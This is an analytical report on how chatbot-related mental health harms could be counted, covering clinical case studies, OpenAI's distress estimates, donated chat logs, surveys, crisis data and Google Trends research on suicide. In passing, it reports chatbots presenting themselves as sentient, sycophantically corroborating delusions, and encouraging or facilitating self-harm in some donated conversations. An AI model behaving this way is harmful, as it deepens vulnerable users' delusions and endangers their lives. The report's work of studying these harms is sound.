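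Little of this changed in 2026. The Vanderbilt study supplied a working set of categories, but nobody has clinically validated its rating system, as Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) points out. No health agency publishes a regular count of these harms, and researchers still call for long-term population studies of how common they are, as in the 2026 case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*.

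### Hospital records

Vanderbilt's cases are credible because clinicians had examined the patients, but there are far too few to fit a weekly model. Twenty-eight cases in about 40 months is about one every six weeks. If cases arose independently at that rate, about 85% of weeks would have none, so the model would be fitted mostly to zeros.

Monthly totals from one hospital would not help much. Suppose the hospital raised an alarm whenever it saw three or more cases in a month. At the average rate, it would raise a false alarm about once in 30 months. If the true rate doubled, it would have only a 16% chance of raising the alarm in any given month.

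Pooling cases from many hospitals would make the counts more precise. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so a weekly count accurate to within about 10% requires 100 cases a week. That would take around 630 centres finding cases at Vanderbilt's rate. A monthly count accurate to within 20% requires only 25 cases, or about 36 centres. A large country could plausibly produce a monthly series, but not a weekly one.

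The low numbers may also explain why clinicians' impressions differ. The Vanderbilt researchers began their study after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. According to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. If a large centre has less than one case a month, a few of its clinicians would see two close together and most would see none.

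All but four of Vanderbilt's 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy, in May 2024. The rate rose from about one case every four months to about one a month. The timing is consistent with GPT-4o being more harmful, but the number of chatbot users was also growing quickly, and clinicians had begun to hear about the problem.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and his colleagues ran a similar search in Denmark. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in 10.7 million notes on 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. In 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways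 that seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or feeling less lonely.

Both studies probably missed many cases. The Danish clinicians did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. The number of cases found also depends on the search terms. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 patients, so a search for that name alone could have missed nearly half.

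The undercount in this reference data is unlikely to stay steady. If it did, a model could still learn from the rises and falls in recorded cases. Østergaard thinks the number of Danish notes rose partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. Clinicians are also being urged to ask patients about chatbot use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* gives them a structured way to do so, and Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, recommends asking regularly. If clinicians asked 10% of patients one year and 30% the next, recorded cases could triple without any more people being harmed. Hospitals could correct for this by recording how many patients they asked and reporting cases as a share of that number.

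Databases of AI incidents do not depend on clinicians' questions, but they count incidents rather than people. The OECD monitor logged the Danish study as one incident, so 38 patients add as much to its total as a news story about one person.

### What a chatbot company can see

A company that runs a chatbot can look for signs of distress in every conversation, including those of people who never see a doctor. In October 2025, the psychiatrists' magazine Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that technology companies did not monitor harm carefully or report it openly. Three weeks later, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column below applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

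| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people showed more than one kind of distress, so the rows cannot be added together. The 560,000 people may not all have been turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, although Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described them that way. Someone in a manic episode, for example, might have been asking for help with a business plan.

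OpenAI warns that its software also flags people who are well. When a condition is rare, a small error rate among the many healthy people can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. The software catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. The company would report 700 per million, or 0.07%, and three in seven of those flags would be false alarms. If an update then doubled the false-alarm rate to 0.06%, the reported figure would rise to 0.10% even if the users had not changed.

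Moore and colleagues checked how often such software is right by having one of Google's Gemini models label messages, then reading every message it marked as containing suicidal or violent thoughts. They agreed with 69 of the 81 it labelled suicidal, but with only 82 of the 133 it labelled violent. The software did not reliably distinguish role play from sincere statements. These conversations came from people who had reported psychological harm, so real cases were fairly common. Among ordinary users, real cases are much rarer, so a larger share of the messages the software flagged would probably be false alarms.

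OpenAI's post gave a single figure for each kind of distress, but fitting a model requires a series of measurements over time. The company also cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and methods would keep changing. Two figures a year apart could therefore differ even if users' mental health had not changed.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

OpenAI's 0.07% and Vanderbilt's 0.013% can't be used to estimate the share of the problem that clinics see, which would come out at about a fifth. The Danish study shows why. Its 38 patients were also 0.07% of the total, and the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence.

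OpenAI counted people who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, as a share of everyone who used ChatGPT that week. Vanderbilt counted patients in whom raters linked psychosis to a chatbot over a period of more than three years, as a share of people already receiving mental health care. OpenAI's figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot, so it would be above zero even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. Vanderbilt's figure leaves out everyone who did not come to Vanderbilt or whose clinician did not mention the chatbot in their notes.

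The difference in time periods alone makes it impossible to convert one figure into the other. A weekly rate of 0.07% would be a yearly rate of 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and 3.6% if different people did each week. The true yearly figure must lie between these, and OpenAI's post does not narrow the range.

### Donated conversations

Researchers outside the companies can study conversations if users share them. Moore and colleagues analysed 4,761 conversations from 19 people, some of whom answered a survey advertised through the press and social media, while others came through the Human Line Project. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated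 self-harm in about 10%.

The logs cover only people who had been harmed, and they can't stay current as new models are released. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the conversations and GPT-5 for 12%. The logs are mainly useful to a monitor for defining the harm and testing software meant to detect it.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, recruited a broader sample of 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants shared their histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and answered the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. The 195 who scored 10 or more, the threshold for at least moderate symptoms, devoted 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for the others.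 They also talked to ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

Sehgal and colleagues then tried to predict from a person's language whether they were above the threshold. Given a random person from above the threshold and another from below it, their best model ranked the first person higher 59.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It correctly flagged about 95 of the 195 people above the threshold and wrongly flagged about 180 others. The researchers conclude that the model is too weak for screening.

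Average behavior would change very little even if users' mental health worsened considerably, which is a problem even for a monitor that does not need to identify individuals. If the share of users with at least moderate symptoms rose from 25% to 30%, a serious deterioration, the averages above imply that the share of conversations about mental health would rise only from 3.75% to 3.88%. A new ChatGPT feature or a new trend in how people use it could easily have a larger effect.

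Sarma's group at UCSF is asking psychiatric patients to donate their chatbot logs so that it can compare the logs with the patients' medical records. This would link conversations to a clinician's diagnosis, which neither of the other studies had, but it would cover only people in treatment.

### Surveys

Some harms never lead to a diagnosis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on assessing chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and "spiritual awakening" experiences that are destabilising but not recognised as mental illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that emotional or social dependence on chatbots correlates with mental health symptoms. Hospitals rarely admit anyone for these problems, so the most practical way to count them is to survey people.

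Most surveys so far have asked about use rather than harm. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German university clinic, cites estimates that roughly 25 to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, but some of the surveys behind that range covered the general population and others only chatbot users. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of psychologists in the APA survey of April 2026 had patients who used AI, but that included patients who used it for fun.

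Therapeutic use is also a poor guide to who develops delusions. Brisson, the founder of the Human Line Project, told Mills Rodrigo that his group had collected conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis, and that only about 5% of them began with someone seeking therapy. In separate interviews with nine people who had been through such episodes, more than half had first used the chatbot for practical tasks, often at work.

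A survey that measured harm directly would need a standard questionnaire, and UCSF Magazine describes a draft of one. Some questions come from existing tests for gambling and gaming problems, such as whether the person has tried and failed to stop. Others are specific to chatbots, such as whether the person can no longer complete tasks without one, prefers it to family and friends, or believes it over a human expert. Sarma stresses that none of these is necessarily a problem on its own.

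Surveys work better for common harms than for rare ones, which they can miss entirely. If 5% of people were dependent on a chatbot, a survey of 1,000 people would usually give an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. If 0.07% had chatbot-related delusions, the same survey would probably find one person or nobody. Results can also drift as people learn new words for their experiences or become less embarrassed to admit them, so the questions and recruitment method should stay the same between rounds.

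### Emergency visits, crisis lines and deaths

Suicidal crises are the only one of the three harms that health services already count in large numbers. Death records are the most complete source, but they arrive far too late to track the effects of chatbots. Emergency department records arrive much sooner. Many departments in the United States send the CDC a record of each visit, including the patient's main complaint, within about a day.

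The drawback is that chatbots would account for an unknown and possibly small part of the total. Suppose a region has 400 emergency visits for self-harm in a typical week, and chatbots add 2%, or eight visits. The weekly total would vary randomly by about 20 visits, so nobody would notice the extra eight. Over a year, the extra 416 visits would stand out from random variation of about 144, but by then the economy, the weather or a change in how hospitals record self-harm could have moved the total by more than 2%.

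Crisis lines also produce figures quickly, and calls do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis. But calls can rise just because a line becomes easier to find. The American suicide and crisis line switched from a ten-digit number to 988 in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, which makes it harder to compare calls in the years before and after its release.

Chatbots now affect crisis-line calls directly. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people in danger to crisis lines, and said in October 2025 that it had expanded access to them. A safer chatbot could therefore increase calls while reducing harm. Anyone using these calls as reference data would need to know how many callers a chatbot had referred, which crisis lines could find out by asking callers.

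### Whether companies should have to share counts

Company data could fill many of these gaps. A weekly count of users flagged for suicidal planning would arrive within days, cover a very large number of people and be specific to chatbot users. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that might give early warning. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who worked on that study, told Mills Rodrigo that more openness from the big companies would lead to better-informed decisions. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since the start of 2026, already requires reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, though New York's similar law does not. A monitor would need frequent reports, because a yearly total could not show what happened in the week after a new model came out.

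Publishing totals threatens privacy much less than publishing conversations would, but small totals can still identify people. Østergaard's group withheld the exact number of patients in every category with fewer than five for this reason. In a county with 6,000 weekly ChatGPT users, OpenAI's rate for psychosis or mania would mean about four people. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting only for states or whole countries. It is harder to avoid scanning everyone's conversations, which a company has to do to produce any count. OpenAI already does this, so publishing its totals would add little intrusion, but a reporting law could force companies that don't scan to start.

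Another objection is that the counts would shift whenever a company changed the software that produces them. The company could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months and publish both results, so that analysts could estimate how much of any jump came from the software. Companies would also need to say when they had changed the chatbot itself, since users might confide more or less in a new model.

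Companies would also be grading themselves. A company whose software detected distress more readily would report more of it than a careless competitor, and so look worse. OpenAI's claim that an update cut undesired responses by 65 to 80% rests on its own definitions of a good response. Outside auditors could test each company's software on the same conversations, but they would need several raters for each one, because the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge its chatbot's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

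Reliable weekly counts from companies would also make search data less necessary, because nowcasting is useful only when official figures are late. Search data would then be useful mainly as an independent check on those counts and as a source of information about chatbots whose makers reported nothing.

### Matching harms to data

Until such counts exist, emergency visits for self-harm are the best reference data for a search-based model. They are frequent enough and reported quickly enough to fit one, although the model would track self-harm from all causes. Delusions are more closely tied to chatbots, but any single hospital records too few of them, so health agencies would do better to count them directly by pooling cases from several dozen hospitals each month. Measuring dependence requires a repeated survey.

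| Harm | Reference data | Lag | Likely cause of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Hospital notes that mention chatbots | About six months from the last record to publication at Vanderbilt | Clinicians ask about chatbots more often |
| Delusions | Company counts of flagged users | Days, if companies published them regularly | New detection software or a new chatbot |
| Suicidal crises | Emergency visits for self-harm | About a day in much of the United States | Changes in how hospitals record self-harm |
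| Suicidal crises | Hospital admissions for self-harm | 6 to 12 months in Canada | Changes in coding or in who gets admitted |
| Suicidal crises | Crisis-line calls | Days to weeks, depending on the line | Easier numbers and referrals by chatbots |
| Suicidal crises | Deaths | Up to two years in Canada | Coroners revise causes of death |
| Suicidal crises | Company counts of flagged users | Days, if companies published them regularly | New detection software or a new chatbot |
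| Dependence | Repeated surveys | About two months for the APA survey | Changes in wording, recruitment or openness |

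## How well searches have tracked suicide and self-harm

Tracking suicide is the closest available test of a search-based monitor for chatbot harm. Coroners and hospitals count suicides, and Google's search data go back to 2004, so researchers have compared the two in many countries. They have usually found a weak link that often changes or disappears in other countries or periods. The models that estimate suicides best combine searches with hospital data and past deaths.

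### Weak links in Canada and Britain

Khodabandehloo and colleagues compared searches in Canada with 57,336 hospitalisations for self-harm and 17,670 suicide deaths from December 2017 to March 2022. The highest correlation was 0.23, between searches for a phrase expressing suicidal intent and deaths three months later. A straight-line relation with those searches therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in deaths (0.23 squared). Searches for the single word "suicide" had no significant correlation with deaths or hospitalisations.

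The effect would also be hard to detect. Each additional point on the Google Trends index for that phrase was associated with 0.48% more deaths, so a 20-point rise would mean about 10% more. Canada had about 80 suicides a week, so that would be about eight extra deaths, and chance alone moves the weekly number by about nine.

Nine of the study's 32 correlations were significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. But eight of the nine involve deaths and come from three similar phrases measured at neighbouring lags, so they may be one finding counted several times. The phrase with the strongest link had nearly the same correlation with deaths at every lag, from 0.19 in the same month to 0.23 three months later. If people typically searched shortly before a crisis, one lag should stand out. Such similar correlations are more like what would appear if searches and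 deaths both moved slowly in the same direction for four years, and Khodabandehloo and colleagues do not describe removing such trends.

Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues (2026) were more careful in their British study, *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths*. They used search terms supplied by 196 mental health patients, and compared monthly searches in England, Wales and Scotland from 2011 to 2022 with suicides in the general population and among mental health patients. After dropping terms with too little data, they tested the remaining 32 against both groups at seven lags, from three months before the deaths to three months after, for a total of 448 correlations (32 × 2 × 7). They then repeated the analysis for 2011 to 2020, because some recent figures for patients were projections.

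Of the 896 correlations tested, 18 (2.0%) were significant, seven over the full period and 11 over the shorter one. The abstract gives the correct percentage but puts the total at 448, which is the number of tests for only one of the two periods.

Whether 18 significant results is a lot depends on how strict the test was. Bojanić and colleagues say they divided the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests. Dividing by all 448 tests would give 0.0001, but their cutoff was 0.002, which is roughly 0.05 divided by the 32 terms. At 0.002, chance would produce about one significant result per period. Some of the correlations look too small to have passed even this looser cutoff. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.24 over 120 months has a p-value of about 0.009. If the researchers had corrected only for the seven lags, the cutoff would be 0.007, and chance would produce about three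 significant results per period.

Either way, seven and 11 results are more than chance would usually produce, so these searches probably carry some information about suicide. However, the tests overlap because patients are part of the general population, so chance results would tend to cluster. The information is also unstable, since only three results appear in both periods even though the shorter period covers ten of the full period's twelve years. The largest of the three links general searches about suicidal thoughts to patients' deaths in the same month, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.38, which account for 10 to 14% of the variation.

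Four of the 18 correlations were negative. Searches for a suicide prevention charity, for example, rose three months before patients' deaths fell. Bojanić and colleagues think people may have found help. That is plausible, but it means a rise in suicide-related searches could be followed by more deaths or fewer, depending on the term. In three other cases, deaths rose first and searches followed a month or two later, perhaps because people were reacting to the deaths. The researchers conclude that Google Trends is probably unsuitable for monitoring suicide in a population.

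### Why earlier studies found stronger links

Some earlier studies reported much stronger correlations. *Estimating suicide occurrence statistics using Google Trends* (Kristoufek, Moat and Preis, 2016) describes a US study that found a correlation of −0.9 between suicides and searches for "suicide", based on four yearly figures. With four points, a correlation has to reach 0.95 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so this one could easily be due to chance.

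Monthly data have a subtler problem. Like the weekly flu figures, neighbouring months resemble each other and are not independent. A standard approximation for the number of independent months is:

independent months ≈ n × (1 − ρs × ρd) / (1 + ρs × ρd)

Here n is the number of months, and ρs and ρd are the correlations between neighbouring months in searches and in deaths. Studies in Japan and Taipei each covered the 72 months from 2004 to 2009. If those months were independent, 95% of chance correlations would lie within 0.23 of zero. With invented but reasonable values of 0.9 for ρs and 0.4 for ρd, the 72 months would be equivalent to about 34 independent months, and the limit would rise to 0.34. The two studies reported correlations between 0.25 and 0.48, so some of them would no longer be statistically significant. A trend or season common to both series would raise the limit further.

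Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017), in *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*, removed these patterns before looking for a link. They first fitted a model that predicted each month's searches from earlier months and, where needed, the time of year. They kept only the errors, the part of the searches that the model did not predict. They then applied the same model to the suicide figures and correlated the two sets of errors. This procedure, called prewhitening, tests whether deaths were unexpectedly high around the times when searches were. Bojanić and colleagues later used it.

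Tran and colleagues calculated 1,043 correlations between searches and suicide deaths in the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Half were smaller than about 0.09, which means they explained less than 1% of the variation. About 87 were statistically significant, compared with the 52 expected by chance. Tran and colleagues regard this as roughly what chance would produce. That is a little generous, since 87 would be far too many if the tests were independent, but the tests overlapped heavily. The team tested the same searches against all suicide deaths and against those in particular age and sex groups, and often tested the same phrase with and without quotation marks.

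The pattern of the results is better evidence against a real link than their number. The two largest correlations were for the same query among older American women. When searches rose, deaths were lower two months later (−0.51) but higher three months later (0.56), and it is hard to think of any behaviour that would cause both. Searches about suicide prevention preceded more deaths among older American men, while searches for "depression" mostly preceded fewer deaths. Results for similar German words differed between Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the Austrian and Swiss results also depended on the day the team downloaded the data.

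Tran and colleagues attribute the failure to two assumptions that such a monitor depends on: that most people searching are suicidal themselves, and that their searches are closely tied to what they do next. Neither assumption seems to be true. Tran and colleagues cite research in which most people who typed suicide-related queries went on to entertainment pages.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of search terms and time lags. Kristoufek and colleagues found that in England, more searches for "suicide" went with more suicides in the same month, while searches for "depression" had no significant link to suicides that month. Barros, Melia and colleagues (2019) report in *The Validity of Google Trends Search Volumes for Behavioral Forecasting* that an earlier study of England and Wales, which also allowed for unemployment and news coverage, found the reverse. The two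 studies covered overlapping years and almost the same population.

Testing more lags creates more chances for a false match. One Japanese study tested 20 search terms at 12 lags each. About 12 of those 240 combinations would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The study reported links between searches and suicides up to 11 months later. Kristoufek and colleagues suspect these were statistical accidents, and a delay of nearly a year would be odd because suicidal crises often develop much faster.

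In Taiwan, few findings carried over from one period to the next. The Taipei study of 2004 to 2009 found that 18 of 37 terms were associated with suicides. *Cross-Correlation Analysis of Monthly Google Search Volume and Suicide in Taiwan, 2012–2022* also tested 37 terms, but only "pain" and "Taiwan economy" predicted an increase in total suicides. It also found a link with "allergy" among people aged 65 and over. If the researchers used an uncorrected 5% cutoff, testing 37 terms at three lags would be expected to produce five or six matches by chance in the total population alone.

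### Estimating deaths the model has not seen

Correlations for individual search terms may understate how well searches can track suicide, because a model can combine several weak signals. The best evidence for search data comes from studies that built such models and tested them on later deaths.

Kristoufek and colleagues began with a baseline model that forecast suicides from the month of the year and the number of suicides 24 months earlier. They used a 24-month lag because English figures took about two years to appear. They then added searches for "depression" and "suicide" in the current month and each of the previous 12. To avoid estimating 26 separate effects, they required each word's effects to follow a smooth curve across the 13 months, which left only six parameters to estimate.

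Search data improved the model, but most of the apparent gain disappeared on new data. Over the period used to fit the models, 2004 to 2013, adding search data doubled the share of variation that the model accounted for, from 23% to 46%. After a penalty for the extra terms, the share rose from 11% to 34%. The researchers then refitted both models to data up to 2011 and tested them on 2012 and 2013. The average error fell only from 7.7% to 7.1%. England had about 370 suicides a month, so the error fell from roughly 29 deaths to 26. (The paper also gives the average error in deaths, falling from 29.6 to 15.1, but 15 deaths out of 370 would be an error of about 4%, so the 15.1 figure is probably a mistake.)

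Barros and colleagues' results for Ireland look much better. Their benchmark was off by an average of 10.35 deaths a month in 2015. Adding searches for "depression" and "feeling down" reduced the error to 6.33, and a neural network that used "feeling down" reduced it to 4.14.

However, Ireland recorded only 425 suicides that year, about 35 a month. If deaths vary randomly around a steady rate of 35, even a forecast of 35 every month would be wrong by about 4.7 deaths on average. No model could therefore be expected to sustain an error as low as 4.14, and with only 12 months in the test, luck could easily account for it. The benchmark was also weak. The simpler search model did only slightly better than guessing 42 deaths every month, roughly the average for 2004 to 2014, which would have given an error of around seven.

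The most impressive results come from the United States. In *Development of a Machine Learning Model Using Multiple, Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Sumner and colleagues (2020) estimated weekly national suicides from eight sources: past deaths, emergency visits, two kinds of helpline calls, and data from Google, YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. They fitted a separate model to each source and combined the estimates with a neural network. They kept the 2017 data for the final test.

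| Data used | Correlation with weekly deaths | Average weekly error | Error in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past deaths only | 0.76 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Google searches only | 0.72 | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Emergency visits only | 0.51 | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Past deaths, emergency visits and helplines | 0.83 | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| All eight sources | 0.81 | 4.0% | 0.6% |

An average error of 4.0% is close to the best possible, because with about 900 suicides a week, chance alone would cause an error of about 2.7%. But Google searches on their own did slightly worse than past deaths on every measure. Adding all four online sources to the health data and past deaths lowered the weekly error by only 0.4 percentage points, and slightly lowered the correlation. It improved the estimate of the yearly rate much more, but that is one number from one year, and weekly errors in opposite directions cancel out in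 it.

*Predicting state level suicide fatalities in the united states with realtime data* (Patel, Sumner and colleagues, 2024) shows that yearly estimates can be accurate even when weekly tracking is poor. It estimated weekly suicide deaths in four states in 2018, again from a mixture of sources. The estimated yearly rates were within 2.8 to 5.3% of the true ones, but the correlations with actual weekly deaths were 0.48 in New York, 0.22 in Colorado and only 0.06 in Louisiana and Utah. A model that gave the correct average every week would get the yearly rate exactly right and never detect a change. In New York, the online sources alone had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.03 for the health data alone, but in Utah neither was useful alone.

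In *Hindcasts and forecasts of suicide mortality in US* (2023), Kandula, Olfson and colleagues ran the broadest test, using monthly data from all 50 states. They grouped 111 search terms into six categories, none of which had a correlation above 0.15 with suicide deaths. Searches about mood and anxiety and searches about suicide prevention both had correlations of about 0.4 with calls to the national crisis line. Searches therefore seem to track demand for help better than deaths, as one would expect when people use Google to find the crisis line's number.

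Kandula and colleagues used searches to nowcast deaths in months that had no official figures yet, and to forecast deaths over the next six months. On their main measure, which scores the whole range of outcomes a model predicts as likely, searches gave no significant improvement over past deaths for nowcasting. Searches did improve the forecasts in every state, but crisis-line calls helped almost exactly as much, and using both together gave no further improvement.

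Searches improved forecasts of the future but, oddly, did not clearly improve estimates of the present. Part of the explanation may be that the forecasts based on past deaths alone were overconfident. The model that produced them filled in missing months with its own estimates and treated those as data, and its forecasts then allowed too little for unusually high or low death rates. Adding any outside signal might have corrected some of this. A monitor mainly has to estimate the present, where the evidence is weaker.

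Searches may be more useful when suicides depart from their past trend. In 2017, American suicides rose faster than that trend, and Choi and colleagues' baseline underestimated them all year. But data on emergency visits corrected that error much better than search data did. A search-based monitor would be most useful in places without such prompt hospital data.

### Searches after "13 Reasons Why"

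Netflix released "13 Reasons Why", a series about a teenage girl's suicide, on 31 March 2017. Public health researcher John Ayers and his colleagues collected American searches containing the word "suicide" from that day until 18 April (San Diego State University, *Netflix's '13 Reasons Why' Linked to Suicidal Thoughts*, 2017). There were 900,000 to 1.5 million more searches than expected, an increase of 19% (Rapaport, *A million more web searches about suicide after '13 Reasons Why'*, 2017). People searched more for crisis lines and prevention, but also for phrases that suggested suicidal intent (Psychiatric News, *Netflix Drama About Teen Suicide Prompts Related Google Searches*, 2017). Ayers told Rapaport that searches often come before action.

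If deaths had risen by 19% too, about 460 more Americans would have died by suicide in those 19 days. That increase would have stood out against the country's roughly 3,900 suicides a month. Researchers instead debated for years about a much narrower effect among young people.

Two studies published in 2019 found an increase in suicides but differed on who was affected. Jeffrey Bridge of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio and his colleagues reported an increase that lasted for months among boys aged 10 to 17, and no significant increase among girls. According to *Media Exposure of Suicidal Behaviour*, a review of earlier reviews, the other study found an increase over three months among people aged 10 to 19, especially among girls and young women.

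Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, argued that Bridge's team had mistaken a rising trend for an effect of the series. Suicide rates among young people had been rising since 2008, and among males aged 15 to 19 they rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. The team's comparison forecast was nearly flat, so any continuation of the trend looked like excess deaths. After Romer adjusted for the trend and for the correlation between neighbouring months, boys' suicides were still high in April 2017, but they had been just as high in March, before the series came out. Girls' suicides rose in April without a similar rise in March, but the increase was small and not statistically significant.

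Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys could also identify with the girl in the story, and that boys account for most suicides at that age. They suggested that advance publicity could explain the rise in March. Romer objected, in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), that this would make the advertising about as harmful as the series. His point about timing is strong, and the publicity explanation would need separate evidence, such as a rise in searches in March. But his analysis does not show that the series was harmless. It may have helped some viewers and harmed others, and monthly totals would show only the net effect. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a later review of 27 articles, found reports of both kinds of effect and could not establish a cause.

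The searches therefore showed within days that the series had caught the public's attention, but could not show how many people it had harmed. A 19% jump in searches after a lawsuit about a chatbot might likewise come with no rise in deaths, or with a rise too small for national figures to confirm.

### The first year of COVID-19

The pandemic was a different kind of test because it changed almost everyone's life at once. Lockdowns, job losses and fear of infection gave people many reasons to look for help with anxiety or loneliness, whether or not they were suicidal. Yet Kandula and colleagues note that the pandemic does not appear to have increased suicides in most American states in 2020. A monitor that assumed any rise in distressed searches would bring as many additional deaths as in earlier years would have predicted an increase that did not happen.

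Kandula and colleagues held back data from 2020 to test their models. All the models except the simplest baseline were less accurate for that year than for earlier ones. The model based on past deaths did worse than the baseline in 19 states because it projected a continued rise in suicides, which had levelled off in 2018. Adding data on searches or crisis-line calls still improved the forecasts, though they remained too high. This supports using searches to correct an outdated trend, but the scores cover the whole year, so they provide little evidence about the first months of the pandemic. The researchers also warn that the relation between searches and suicide may have changed.

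Such a change would affect other studies too. About half of the weeks in the Canadian data fall after the pandemic began, and a correlation over the whole period cannot show whether searches meant the same thing before and after. In Britain, leaving out 2021 and 2022 changed most of the list of significant terms. This may be partly because the death figures for those years were projected, but the pandemic may also have contributed.

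## Getting stable numbers out of Google Trends

Google Trends estimates its figures from a sample of searches, so downloads of the same query on different days can differ, as Tran and colleagues found for Austria and Switzerland. Anyone who builds a monitor has to separate real changes in searching from changes in the sample and in Google's method.

### Ways to get the data

The Google Trends website gives daily values for periods of up to 270 days, weekly values for up to five years and monthly values for anything longer, according to a guide by the psychologists Moon and Barlev (2026). Google's *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini* describes a redesigned page that compares up to eight terms. Google is phasing out the old page, as Seyfferth reported in December in *Google Trends* (2026). Many researchers automated downloads with pytrends, a free program that Google never supported.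 Its developers archived it in April 2025, according to Rijo's *Explaining Google Trends* (2026).

Google also has two interfaces that send data straight to a researcher's software. The older one, Google Health Trends, is open to researchers who apply. It returns the estimated probability that a search includes a given term, multiplied by 10 million, so values from different requests are comparable. Users must agree not to share the data.

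In July 2025, Google (2025) announced a more general interface that also keeps the same scale from one request to the next. Its data go back 1,800 days and end two days before the present. Google planned to admit the first testers in mid-September 2025 and to "start very small", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications*. In August 2026 the interface was still a test version that required an application, and Rijo found no date for a general release. A health agency could reasonably apply, but its monitor should not depend on getting access.

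### What Google does to the numbers

Google does not disclose the size of its sample. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons say in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* that they asked Google and got no reply. Silk, in *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy*, puts the sample at about 10% of searches. Google removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time. It also removes queries that contain apostrophes or other special characters. The apostrophe rule matters for monitoring mental health because people often describe distress in phrases that begin with "I'm" or "I can't".

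When too few people have searched for a term, Google Trends shows a 0. Google keeps the threshold secret, so a 0 could mean no searches or quite a few. A very low value above the threshold appears as "<1".

Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that for rare terms the noise can look like a spike in searches. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, social media users shared charts that seemed to show that people in Israel and Iran had searched for an attacker's name beforehand. Google told Silk that such spikes may not reflect any searches. A monitor that tracks a rare phrase about chatbots could raise false alarms for the same reason.

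Finally, Google rounds the rescaled values to whole numbers. Rounding hides the most detail when a series has one huge peak. Suppose a lawsuit makes searches for a term 50 times as common as usual for one week. That week would score 100 and ordinary weeks would score 2, so searches in an ordinary week would have to rise by about a quarter to score 3. Moon and Barlev suggest downloading the periods before and after such a peak separately.

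### How much the numbers change between downloads

In *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues repeatedly sent Google the same requests for three German search terms over several weeks in 2020. The table gives the average standard deviation between downloads, as a percentage of the mean value.

| Term | Daily values | Weekly values | Monthly values |
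|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa" | 5.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| "dachdecker" (roofer) | 12.8% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| "kurzarbeit" (short-time work) | 34.2% | 75.4% | 100.9% |

Data for the two terms with steady search demand became more reliable over longer periods, but data for "kurzarbeit" became less reliable. Few Germans searched for it until the pandemic, when employers cut working hours and searches soared. Over the longer periods, most values were tiny next to that peak, and many were 0 in some downloads but not in others. "AI psychosis" probably has a similar history, with very few searches for years and then sudden publicity.

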